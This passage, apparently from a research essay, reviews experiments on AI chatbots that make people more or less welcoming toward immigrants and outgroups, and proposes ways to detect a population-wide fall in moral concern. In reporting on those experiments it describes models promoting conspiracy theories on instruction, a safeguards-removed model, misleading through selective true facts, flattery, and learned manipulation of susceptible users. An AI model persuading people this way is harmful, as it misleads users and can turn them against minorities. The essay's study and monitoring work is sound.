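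In the common-identity conversations, the chatbot stressed the place, problems and future that participants share with Latin American immigrants. In the dual-identity conversations, it argued that immigrants can be both Latin American and American. In the separate-identity conversations, it stressed language barriers and conflicting values. A control group talked about technology. Afterward, participants said how they saw the immigrants and how willing they were to help them, for example by donating or signing petitions. They could also enter an email address to hear from up to three organizations that assist immigrants.

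The table shows each group's difference from the control group in standard deviations. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| | Common identity | Dual identity | Separate identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees immigrants as a separate group | −0.32* | −0.29* | −0.04 |
| Sees them as both American and a distinct group | 0.07 | 0.39* | 0.10 |
| Sees them simply as Americans | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
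| Thinks diversity benefits society | 0.21 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Willing to give | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Willing to act politically | 0.24* | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Email sign-ups | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.13 |

Both inclusive conversations weakened the sense that immigrants are a separate group, but neither made people see them simply as fellow Americans. Willingness to act rose after the common-identity conversation, though the difference across all four groups was not significant. Sign-ups, the only measure of behavior, did not change significantly in any group.

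The separate-identity conversation had no measurable effect on any outcome. The experiment was large enough to show that any increase in the sense of separateness was probably smaller than the reduction from the inclusive conversations. The inclusive conversations reduced it by about half a point on the questionnaire's scale, and the results are consistent with the separate-identity conversation having increased it by at most about a quarter of a point.

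The contrast may still be exaggerated because of how Jeboda and colleagues chose whom to analyze. They asked participants what the chatbot had mainly talked about and excluded those who answered incorrectly. This removed 8 percent of the separate-identity group and 25 percent of the dual-identity group. It would have removed 65 percent of the common-identity group, but many of them thought the chatbot had argued for dual identities, and the researchers accepted that answer too, which reduced the exclusions to 35 percent. People who correctly recognized an inclusive message may have been more open to it from the start. If so, the exclusions made the inclusive conversations look more effective than they were, while barely affecting the result for the separate-identity conversations.

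### Why the separating conversation may have failed

Jeboda and colleagues point out that participants had only one short conversation. That may explain why behavior didn't change, especially since participants signed up for an average of only 0.26 of the three organizations. It can't explain why the inclusive conversations changed how people saw immigrants and the separating one didn't, because all the conversations were equally short.

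They also note that the chatbot used arguments rather than emotional appeals. This could explain the difference if hostility depends more on fear and disgust than solidarity depends on sympathy. The British experiments give some reason to doubt this, because facts persuaded people better than stories did, but those experiments tested opinions on political issues rather than feelings about a group. The content may have mattered more than the tone. The separating chatbot's instructions were about language, values and friction between groups, whereas radio propaganda in Rwanda portrayed Tutsis as enemies whom Hutus had to kill.

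Another explanation is that participants had already made up their minds. American politicians were attacking Latin American immigration at the time, and most participants brought up immigrants' legal status themselves. A chatbot that stressed differences would have told them little they hadn't heard. If so, the result may not apply to a group that people know little about, because hostile claims about it would be new to them.

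The chatbot may also have weakened the argument it was told to make. Jeboda and colleagues used software to compare the transcripts with each message the chatbot had to promote. The theme of a shared American identity was about as common in the separate-identity conversations as in the common-identity ones. A model whose training leads it to mention common ground may be bad at arguing against it, but a company or government could train it out of that habit.

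### Arguing for and against the same belief

A fairer test of symmetry would start with undecided people, whose views have equal room to move in either direction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model that argued for or against it.

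A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects was not statistically significant, so people were apparently no harder to mislead than to correct. The ordinary version promoted conspiracy theories about as readily and as effectively.

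Arguing against a theory produced changes of 40 points or more in 16 percent of participants, compared with 7 percent for promoting it. Arguing against a theory also made people much less willing to share a social media post supporting it, while promoting it did little to make them more willing, perhaps because they worried about their reputations. If people are equally cautious about sharing hostile claims, a chatbot could make many of them privately more suspicious of a minority without much change in what they post.

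After the model had promoted a theory, a second conversation correcting its false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. But this correction came immediately, and people who hear false claims about a minority from a chatbot at home may never get one.

When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief by just 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11.0. Newer models differed when told to promote conspiracy theories. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against them and lowered belief by 14 points, but Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised it by 16 to 23 points.

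A rule against false claims protects people only partly. In the two GPT-4o experiments without such a rule, promoting a theory raised belief in it by about 11 points even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations. The model could mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Similarly, a chatbot could list real robberies by asylum seekers without saying how rare they are.

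Most of these conspiracy theories were not about outsiders, so the experiments don't show that concern for a minority would fall as easily as it rises. But accusations of conspiracy have often helped turn people against minorities, as in Nazi propaganda.

### When the model leans one way

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) found an asymmetry that seems to come mostly from the model. They studied 616 people in Britain, most of whom spent about ten minutes talking aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model a position to hold, but they never told it to persuade anyone. Participants rated their view from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far).

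People whose chatbot was assigned to argue that feminism had not gone far enough moved 0.96 points toward that view, compared with people who only recorded their own opinions. Those whose chatbot was assigned to argue that it had gone too far moved 0.38 points the other way. A chatbot with no assigned position also moved people 0.37 points toward "not far enough". Compared with that default, assigning the first position shifted opinions by 0.59 points and assigning the second shifted them by 0.75. So the instructions had about equal effects in both directions, and the asymmetry came from the effect the chatbot had by default.

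The model also responded to people differently when the position it argued went against its leaning. When it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it addressed the reasons of 83 percent of the people who disagreed with it. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it did so for only 25 percent, and it changed the subject more often. Frantzi and colleagues mention other possible explanations. Widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far may be scarcer, and people may hesitate to express antifeminist views.

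A model's leaning can also vary with the task. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) reports an influence that seems to go in the opposite direction. A chatbot might defend feminism when asked about it and still give men and women different advice about work and children, so testing its stated opinions wouldn't be enough to predict its influence.

### Experiments meant to make people more welcoming

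Researchers have more often tested whether AI can improve attitudes toward outsiders than whether it can worsen them. The title of *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) gives a typical result. Chen, Kalla and colleagues compared a chatbot with human persuasion in a larger study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). They randomly assigned 5,198 people to a chatbot, a persuasive video or an unrelated video. The chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for lower college tuition. In the persuasive video, a teacher described students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status.

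The chatbot raised support for undocumented immigrants' access to tuition and benefits by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the video raised it by 0.35. People responded the same way whether the chatbot said it was an AI or claimed to be human. Newer models may be more persuasive than people, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an advantage even over experts.

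Chen and colleagues' second experiment included a conservative position, opposition to a higher minimum wage, but they didn't test a chatbot that argued against immigrants. Supporting a benefit for undocumented students also isn't quite the same as caring about them, since someone could support it because educated workers pay more tax.

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,960 American Democrats and Republicans, using chatbots that played a typical supporter of the other party. People found the chatbots much easier to face than real opponents. The average participant would spend almost ten minutes contemplating their own death to avoid talking to a real opponent for three minutes, but only five to avoid talking to the chatbot.

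In one study, Democrats who talked to a Republican chatbot about the environment rated Republicans 29 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17 for those who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot or played a video game. In another, 67 percent of participants who had talked to a chatbot from the other party chose to talk to a real opponent rather than think about death, compared with 61 percent of the control group.

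The chatbots seem to have worked largely by correcting mistakes. Democrats greatly underestimated how much Republicans care about buying environmentally friendly products. The Republican chatbot's answers also understated this, but by less, so they brought Democrats closer to the truth. But Republicans who talked to the Democratic chatbot also came to feel warmer toward Democrats, even though they began with a fairly accurate idea of Democrats' views and the chatbot's answers were less accurate than theirs. None of the five studies tested a chatbot told to make the other party look bad.

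### How long the effects last

The follow-up results vary a great deal.

| Study | What changed | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth toward the other party | 1 week | about 21% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Rule-based judgment | 2 weeks | 59% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Outcome-based judgment | 2 weeks | 74% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political opinions | 1 month | 36–42% |
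| Chen and colleagues | Support for undocumented immigrants' access to benefits | 5 weeks | 57% |

Even the 21 percent may be too high, because it comes from a comparison of ranks that the researchers had not planned. In their planned analysis, the remaining difference in warmth was about 1 point out of 100 and was not statistically significant. Jeboda and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which a chatbot weakened people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and the effect was just as strong two months later. Changes in feelings about a group may therefore fade faster than changes in opinions and factual beliefs, although these studies differ in too many ways to establish that.

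Whether AI could gradually narrow a population's concern depends on what happens to the part of each conversation's effect that remains after the initial fading. If the same share of the accumulated effect fades between conversations, the total will level off, as the drop did in the earlier feed example. But if 60 percent of each effect fades quickly and the rest is permanent, the total can keep growing until the person's judgments can't shift any further. The studies in the table can't distinguish these cases because none reports more than one follow-up.

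The best available evidence suggests that the effects do not build up much with repetition. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment rather than a single session in which people agreed to discuss an assigned topic. Finding little effect on political views over two months doesn't rule out an effect on moral concern over several years, but it makes multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations people have risky.

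Chen and colleagues estimate that a campaign using chatbots would spend $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary methods, but would find it much harder to reach large numbers of people. A company whose assistant already has a billion users wouldn't face that obstacle, because it wouldn't have to attract people to its chatbot.

### Harder to narrow or less often tested

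Only one of these experiments told a chatbot to emphasize the differences between participants and an outgroup. The chatbot talked to the 178 people in this separate-identity group about language and values rather than danger. Researchers have good reason not to test stronger attempts to narrow moral concern, since a successful experiment would leave participants more hostile to real people. But because narrowing has been tested so little, the larger number of positive results for widening is weak evidence that widening is easier.

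When researchers pushed people from similar starting points in opposite directions, the average effects were usually about equal. This was true of belief in conspiracy theories, of rule-based and outcome-based judgment, and roughly true of views on feminism after accounting for the model's own leaning. None of these measures moral concern, but together they make it less likely that people have a general resistance to being moved in the worse direction.

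Narrowing could still be harder for reasons specific to moral concern. Most people want to think of themselves as decent, and they may notice an attempt to make them callous sooner than an attempt to make them kind. A persuader could avoid being noticed by never asking anyone to care less, and instead claiming, for example, that refugees are dangerous or that helping them takes homes from local families.

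Narrowing moral concern may be much harder than widening it, but for now it seems more likely that researchers have tested it less often. The clearest obstacles in these experiments came from the models, which brought up common ground, argued poorly against their own leanings or refused to promote falsehoods. Those obstacles may protect users of today's most popular chatbots, but developers can reverse the choices behind them.

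## How a population-wide contraction could be detected

If developers did reverse those choices, researchers trying to detect the effect on the public would have to show that people's moral concern had fallen, by measuring it the same way at two dates. They would also have to show that an AI system caused the fall, by comparing people who used the system with similar people who didn't. Showing one wouldn't establish the other, because concern might drop during a war that has nothing to do with chatbots, or a chatbot might narrow its users' concern slightly while other events widened everyone's.

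### How many people to ask

The simplest way to look for a fall is to put the same questions to a new random sample every year. Two samples from an unchanged population will still differ a little by chance. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of mistaking a chance difference for a real one, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. For two independent surveys of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

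n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the fall, measured in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80 percent chance. The table applies this formula to ratings of outgroup members on the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which run from 0 to 3 and had a standard deviation of 0.74 in Crimston and colleagues' American sample.

| Fall in standard deviations | Fall in points | Equivalent to moving outgroups down one band for | People needed in each survey |
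|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 1 person in 7 | 390 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 1 person in 14 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 1 person in 27 | 6,280 |
| 0.02 | 0.015 | 1 person in 68 | 39,200 |

Detecting a fall half as large requires four times as many people. Two ordinary national polls of 1,000 people each would detect a fall of 0.1 only about 60 percent of the time and would nearly always miss a fall of 0.02.

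Interviewing the same people twice requires fewer participants, because stable differences between people cancel out. If their two sets of answers correlate at r, the formula becomes 15.7 × (1 − r) / d². With the correlation of .61 that Crimston and colleagues found over five weeks, 612 people would be enough to detect a fall of 0.1. Over several years the correlation would probably be lower, and at .40 the number rises to about 940. Only 54 percent of Crimston and colleagues' participants came back after five weeks. If the people who drop out are the ones who have come to care less about others, the survey will underestimate the decline.

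Surveying more people doesn't correct for bias in how they were recruited. Two early samples from the same online marketplace differed by about 0.8 standard deviations, eight times the fall that can be detected with a sample of 1,570 people. If a polling company changes how it recruits people between two surveys, a larger sample will only make researchers more confident in a false result.

Some surveys from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could serve as a baseline. Kirkland and colleagues had already used the full scale in 36 countries. *Predicting attitudinal and behavioral responses to COVID-19 pandemic using machine learning* describes a pandemic survey in which people reported how far their concern extended, with 16 options from immediate family to all things in existence. Neither survey can serve as a baseline for the effects of social media feeds, which had already been ranking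 posts by engagement for years.

### Dividing money with a stranger

When people rate how much they care about different groups, they can rate every group highly. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, asked people to divide money instead. Between September 2020 and February 2021, the polling company Gallup put their questions to about 64,000 people in nationally representative samples from 60 countries. Respondents divided a hypothetical $1,000, or a comparable local sum, between two people with the same standard of living. In some questions, one recipient was a relative, friend, neighbor, or person of the same religion or ethnicity, and the other was a random stranger from the same country. In another, the recipients were a random compatriot and a random person from anywhere in the world.

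On average, the more distant person received between 26 percent of the money (in China, India and Israel) and 46 percent (in Ethiopia). A standard economic model predicts that a respondent who gives weight *a* to the closer person's well-being and *b* to the stranger's will give the closer person a share of *a* / (*a* + *b*). Someone who cares three times as much about a friend as about a stranger would therefore give the friend $750 of the $1,000. Like any division of a fixed total, the task can detect a selective contraction but not a general one.

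It helps to separate values from beliefs. Cappelen and colleagues told some respondents to assume that both recipients were equally good people, and this hardly changed the answers. If a country's gifts to foreigners fell in later years, repeating the survey with that instruction would show whether people had only come to think worse of foreigners' character.

The answers are hypothetical and only loosely related to behavior. Within countries, people who split the money equally were about 6 percentage points more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month than people who gave strangers nothing. Some respondents also seem to have mixed up the recipients. Cappelen and colleagues reversed the answers of 6.8 percent of respondents, most of whom had appeared to give more to strangers than to their own group. If clearer instructions in a later survey stopped 3 percent of respondents from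 giving everything to the stranger by mistake, the average share for strangers could drop by as much as 3 percentage points without any change in concern.

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2026), in *How to properly measure moral universalism*, criticize an earlier American version of the questions. The recipients in that version had the same income, but the same income buys more in a poor country. The global survey's phrase "the same standard of living" avoids part of this problem. Another of their objections still applies. About 70 percent of Americans are Christian, so when a Christian divides money between a fellow Christian and a random American, the random American is probably Christian too. Suppose Christians would give 50 percent to a stranger they knew was Christian and 30 percent to one they knew was not. If they weighted these amounts by the odds, they would give a random American 44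 percent. If the Christian share of the population fell to half, they would give 40 percent and seem more parochial, though only the country's religious makeup had changed. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne recommend specifying that the stranger doesn't belong to the group.

Aging could mislead researchers in a similar way. Younger people gave strangers more in almost every country. If that difference comes from age itself, an aging population will give less on average even if people of each age give as much as before.

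### Aid, asylum, law and violence

Official records show what governments and people did, but the figures in them often change for reasons unrelated to concern. Donor countries can count the cost of housing refugees at home for the first year as foreign aid, so a country's aid figure can rise while it sends less money abroad. A few officials can also cause large changes in the figures. The Trump administration closed the American aid agency, USAID, in 2025, but the closure by itself doesn't show that Americans had come to care less about foreigners.

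A country's asylum acceptance rate depends on who applies. Suppose a country accepts 90 percent of applicants fleeing a war and 10 percent of everyone else. If the two groups are equally large, it accepts half of all applicants. If the war ends and people fleeing it fall to a fifth of applicants, the country accepts 26 percent, even though it treats each kind of case as before. Researchers should therefore compare decisions on similar cases.

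Laws change rarely and can outlast the attitudes behind them. Records of violence depend on police reporting. The FBI first reported 7,262 hate crime incidents for 2021, fewer than the year before, because many police departments hadn't yet switched to its new reporting system. The total rose to 10,840 after the FBI added missing reports. Records like these are most useful for checking a fall in moral concern that surveys have already found, especially when several kinds of record worsen for the same group and not for others.

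### Reading newspapers and speeches by computer

Texts can extend the record to years before anyone ran a survey. *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) examines 93,977 New York Times paragraphs that mentioned LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015. It looks for four components of dehumanization: negative evaluation, denial of agency, moral disgust and comparison to vermin.

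Mendelsohn and colleagues mainly used a program that gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. To measure how much the newspaper likened gay people to vermin, they averaged the vectors of words such as "rats" and "cockroaches" and calculated how close that average was to the vector for "gay" in each year. They did the same for "American" to distinguish changes in how the newspaper wrote about one group from changes in its style.

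By most of these measures, LGBTQ people appeared in more humanizing contexts over time. But the word "homosexual" was no further from vermin or disgust at the end than at the beginning, and after 2000 it moved closer to disgust. By 2015 its nearest neighbors included "pedophilia" and "bestiality". In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought gay relations should be legal rose from 32 percent in 1986 to 73 percent in 2019, so someone who tracked only "homosexual" would have wrongly inferred that concern for gay people was falling. The newspaper had largely switched to "gay", and by 2013 it used "homosexual" mostly for clinical or sexual references and for quoting or paraphrasing other people. Researchers therefore need to track every common name for a group.

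These measures can also count a newspaper's reports of cruelty toward a group as the newspaper's own hostility. Only three paragraphs explicitly mentioned vermin, and Mendelsohn and colleagues describe all three as criticizing the comparison. They also asked people to rate the paragraphs that scored as most and least dehumanizing. Raters saw the largest difference between the two sets in the attitudes of people described in the articles, and the smallest in the attitudes of the writers. Honest reporting on a wave of attacks could therefore be mistaken for a contraction of moral concern. One component failed the check, since raters saw no significant difference in agency between the paragraphs that scored highest and lowest on it.

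Card, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches*, covered a much longer period. They identified about 200,000 speeches on immigration among 17 million speeches in Congress between 1880 and 2020. Research assistants labeled several thousand passages as favorable, neutral or hostile to immigration. Card and colleagues trained a language model on these labels to classify the rest, then subtracted the percentage of hostile speeches from the percentage of favorable ones.

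The average tone of congressional speeches about immigration was negative until the 1940s and has been mostly positive since the early 1950s. But this average hides a gap between the parties, which have diverged since the late 1970s. Democrats are now more favorable than ever, while Republicans are about as negative as the average member was in the 1920s, when Congress imposed strict quotas. The average also hides an equally large gap, roughly, between speeches that mention Mexican immigrants and those that mention Italian immigrants, with the former much more negative.

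The model agreed with the human labels on tone only 65 percent of the time, though it seldom confused favorable and hostile tones. Such errors matter less in an average of thousands of speeches, if they stay the same over time. Card and colleagues found similar trends when they trained separate models on early and late speeches, which suggests that changes in vocabulary didn't produce the result.

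They also looked for metaphors that a list of insults would miss. They removed the word for immigrants from a sentence and had another language model estimate which words might fill the gap. In a sentence about "the herding of these" people into stockades, the model gave a high probability to words for animals. Its estimates correlated at .73 with human readers' judgments. In the past two decades, Republicans' speeches have contained significantly more of these implied metaphors than Democrats' speeches.

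Members of Congress aren't a sample of the public, and their tone was only weakly related to opinion in their states. Short time series are even riskier to rely on. *United States politicians' tone became more negative with 2016 primary campaigns* covers 12 years of quotations, in which negative language declined for more than six years before it jumped in June 2015. According to the study, the decline may have been a brief exception to a longer rise.

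### Why people always think morality is declining

Asking people whether others have become less caring is an almost useless way to detect a contraction. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) covers 177 questions about moral change that pollsters asked Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 percent of them, most people said that morality had declined. Results were similar in 59 other countries. If people were right every time, kindness and honesty would have been declining for seventy years.

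Mastroianni and Gilbert then examined 107 questions about the present, such as whether people had recently let a stranger go ahead of them in line. Answers changed very little between 1965 and 2020. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 percent of the variation. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear mostly bad news about strangers and forget wrongs faster than kindnesses, so the present seems worse than the past.

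Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* objects that a large change can produce a tiny percentage of this kind. The share of Americans who say most people can be trusted fell from about 45 to 30 percent over five decades, yet the year explains only 0.8 percent of the variation in answers. The blogger was unsure how to interpret the statistic, but the arithmetic supports the objection. A steady fall of d standard deviations explains about d²/12 of the variation. Trust fell by about 0.31 standard deviations, which gives 0.8 percent. A fall of 0.1 standard deviations would explain less than 0.1 percent.

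Mastroianni and Gilbert show that people's sense of moral decline is poor evidence that morality has declined, but they don't rule out a contraction large enough to matter. Most of their questions also concern everyday decency, which could hold steady while concern for foreigners or animals fell.

The meaning of a question can change even when its wording doesn't. Mastroianni and Gilbert compare the word "moral" to "heavy" in "heavy traffic", which drivers in 1942 and 2022 would judge by different standards. Similarly, "refugee" might make people think of families from a neighboring country in one year and of young men from a distant country in another. Ratings of refugees would then change because people were rating a different group.

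Asking about specific acts helps detect a contraction, though people's circumstances can still affect their answers. According to Astral Codex Ten, Americans are about as likely as in the 1960s to say they would be afraid to walk alone at night near home, although violent crime is about 2.5 times as common. Many people had moved to safer suburbs, so they were answering about different neighborhoods. A better question for monitoring moral concern would describe a particular refugee and ask whether the respondent would accept a fixed sacrifice to help them, such as a tax equal to one day's pay.

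### When the answers come from machines

Because total scores can hide shifts, researchers have to examine each category on the Moral Expansiveness Scale separately, which increases the risk of false alarms. With ten categories and a 5 percent risk for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent if the categories vary independently. Lowering the risk for each category to 0.5 percent reduces that chance to about 5 percent, but raises the sample needed to detect a fall of 0.1 from 1,570 to about 2,660.

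AI could also hide a contraction by contaminating survey data. People who take online surveys for money can have a chatbot answer for them. Suppose people's average rating of outgroups falls from 1.54 to 1.47, but chatbots complete 10 percent of the second survey and give outgroups an average of 2.3. The measured average would be about 1.55, hiding the fall. Someone who wanted to cause alarm could instead flood a survey with hostile answers.

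In-person interviews with people chosen from a list of addresses would mostly prevent this, but they take far more money and time. Running a smaller set of interviews alongside an online survey would at least show whether their results were diverging.

Posts are harder to protect, because a few operators can write thousands of hateful ones with AI, and ordinary users increasingly have it polish what they write. Public language could then become more hostile, or more polite, without any change in what people think. Texts collected after 2022 are therefore weaker evidence of public attitudes than older ones, though they still show what people are reading.

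### Tracing a fall to an AI system

Suppose interviews confirm that concern for foreigners has fallen by 0.1 standard deviations since a chatbot became popular. Wars, elections and price changes over the same period could also have caused the fall. The most direct way to isolate the chatbot's effect is a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group of users who don't get a feature that everyone else has. Companies routinely run such tests to see whether a feature increases use, and they could also ask both groups about moral concern.

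To detect a difference of 0.02 with a holdout, researchers would need 39,200 answers from each group. If 5 percent of users reply to a survey, the company would have to invite about 785,000 people in each group, which is feasible only for the largest products. Researchers would also have to check that the feature didn't affect who replied.

Holdouts miss effects that spread between people. If a chatbot feature makes its users more hostile and they persuade friends in the holdout, both groups will change, and the difference between them will understate the harm. Companies could instead turn the feature on or off for whole towns. But residents of a town tend to resemble each other, so each extra person interviewed there adds less information. With 200 interviews in each town and a correlation of 0.01 between residents, detecting a fall of 0.1 takes about 4,700 people on each side instead of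 1,570. That means 24 towns with the feature and 24 without.

Companies often release products at different times in different countries, which allows a cheaper comparison. Suppose the average rating of foreigners falls by 0.08 points in a country that gets a feature in January and by 0.03 in a similar country that doesn't have it yet. The 0.05-point difference is an estimate of the feature's effect, if the two countries would otherwise have changed equally. This method compares four surveys instead of two, so each survey needs twice as many people, or about 3,140 to detect a difference of 0.1.

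The assumption of equal change is often doubtful. Companies choose where to launch first, and a government that delays a product may differ from others in ways that also affect attitudes. Interruptions in access can help, but they are usually brief. Italy's data protection authority kept ChatGPT offline for about four weeks in 2023, which was probably too short for anyone's values to change.

Such results can be fragile. In a similar comparison, Cappelen and colleagues found that people who had lived longer under democracy shared more with strangers, after accounting for age and country. The result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left the apparently reversed answers uncorrected.

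Outside audits examine the system instead of its users. Testers can open accounts with different interests and record what a feed shows them, or ask a chatbot the same questions about refugees while posing as a sympathetic user, a hostile one and a lonely one. Testing with varied users matters because, in simulations, models learned to manipulate only the few users who rewarded manipulation. An audit can show that a new version's output is more hostile to outsiders, but not whether anyone's concern has changed as a result.

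Researchers outside the companies also need data about real users. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers the right to request internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025, list the results of companies' own tests of new features among the data researchers may request. The research must concern a "systemic risk", such as harm to fundamental rights or public debate. A loss of concern for a minority might qualify, but a loss of concern for chickens probably wouldn't. Access to data doesn't let researchers order a new experiment. Whether the law covers a chatbot depends on how regulators classify it.

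### Comparing AI's influence with public deliberation

A system can change people's views without harming them, for example by teaching them something. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging a model's influence by comparing it with the effect of a *deliberative poll*. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens state their opinions, read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups, question competing experts and then state their opinions again.

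Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, energy and chatbots from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six leading AI models. Three-quarters of the participants discussed one of the topics with their assigned model, for an average of ten minutes, and the rest talked about travel.

Across the proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the deliberative polls. People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern. But deliberation had brought opinions closer together, while conversations with the models left them slightly further apart. Deliberation had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points out of 10, but the conversations with the models didn't. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have flattered people more than a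 fellow citizen with opposing views would.

The study found no clear differences between the six models, but only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. With that few people, it could reliably detect a difference between two models on any one proposal only if the difference was at least 0.6 standard deviations.

Deliberation is a reasonable standard for questions that mainly affect the people deliberating, because people can agree on a fair procedure without agreeing on the right answer. It is a much weaker standard for moral concern, because those who stand to lose don't take part. A panel of citizens could hear balanced evidence, treat each other with respect and conclude that foreigners deserve less help. A model that shifted people's views the same way would do well on the benchmark. Adding advocates for foreigners or animals would help, but someone would have to decide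 who gets an advocate, which is part of what people disagree about.

The comparison could also miss a consistent slant. Suppose deliberation changes support for three proposals to help foreigners by +0.6, 0 and −0.6 points, and a model changes it by +0.3, −0.3 and −0.9. The two sets of changes are perfectly correlated, but the model leaves support for each proposal 0.3 points lower than deliberation does. Researchers should therefore report the average difference as well as the correlation.

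The benchmark currently provides little information about outsiders. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. They also acknowledge that organizers' choice of briefing materials can't be entirely neutral, that all the participants were American, and that a model might sometimes inform people better than deliberation does. They advise against training models to match the polls.

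### A monitoring plan and its limits

A country could combine these methods as follows.

| What to measure | Scale | What should raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for outgroups, marginalized people, animals and future generations | 3,400 interviews a year | A fall of 0.075 standard deviations from the baseline in any of the four |
| Division of money between a compatriot and a foreigner, including some real donations | The same interviews | A statistically significant fall in the foreigner's share |
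| Language about particular groups, compared with language about others | Monthly, in news, speeches and posts | A change that lasts six months, as a reason for extra interviews |
| Concern among users with and without a major AI feature | 39,200 answers from each group after a year | A difference of 0.014 standard deviations |
| Each new model's answers about outsiders, to varied users | Before release and every few months | A clear shift against outsiders since the last version |

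The survey thresholds are smaller than the changes they are meant to detect because estimates vary by chance. If an alarm required a measured fall of 0.1, a true fall of 0.1 would trigger it only half the time. A threshold of 0.075 raises that to about 80 percent. The sample of 3,400 interviews is large enough to test four categories at once and to make up for the precision lost when pollsters weight a sample to match the population.

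The standard scale doesn't include future generations, so the survey would have to add them. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) measured concern for future people both with and without a fixed total, and short exercises raised it either way. Asking both kinds of question would help distinguish a general decline from a selective one.

A single alarm should lead to a second survey with new people rather than a public warning, because even a 5 percent annual risk of a false alarm makes one fairly likely within ten years. If the second survey confirms the fall, researchers should check whether gifts and official records have changed too, and then compare each feature's users with the holdouts. If a feature's users show less concern, that would justify withdrawing the feature while researchers investigate. If users and non-users don't differ, the cause probably lies elsewhere, or the effect has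 already spread to everyone.

A difference of 0.02 between users and non-users matters even if the national average is steady, because a yearly effect of that size would add up to 0.1 in five years if none of it faded. Researchers should keep surveying some people after the holdout ends to measure how much of the effect fades.

The plan would miss a change confined to a few people. If one person in a hundred stopped caring about outgroups entirely, the average would fall by about 0.015 points, far too little to raise an alarm, though that many people could commit a lot of violence. The plan would also miss contraction in a single town, or toward a group that nobody thought to ask about. Murderers and terrorists already rate so close to 0 that the scale could barely record a further loss, and it can't measure active ill will.

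A survey in peacetime also wouldn't show what people would accept in an emergency. Interviewers could describe an imaginary war, but that may make people more willing to approve of killing civilians. The plan also depends on companies agreeing to run holdouts and a government publishing the results. A government that was using AI to turn its citizens against a minority would not run holdouts or publish the results.
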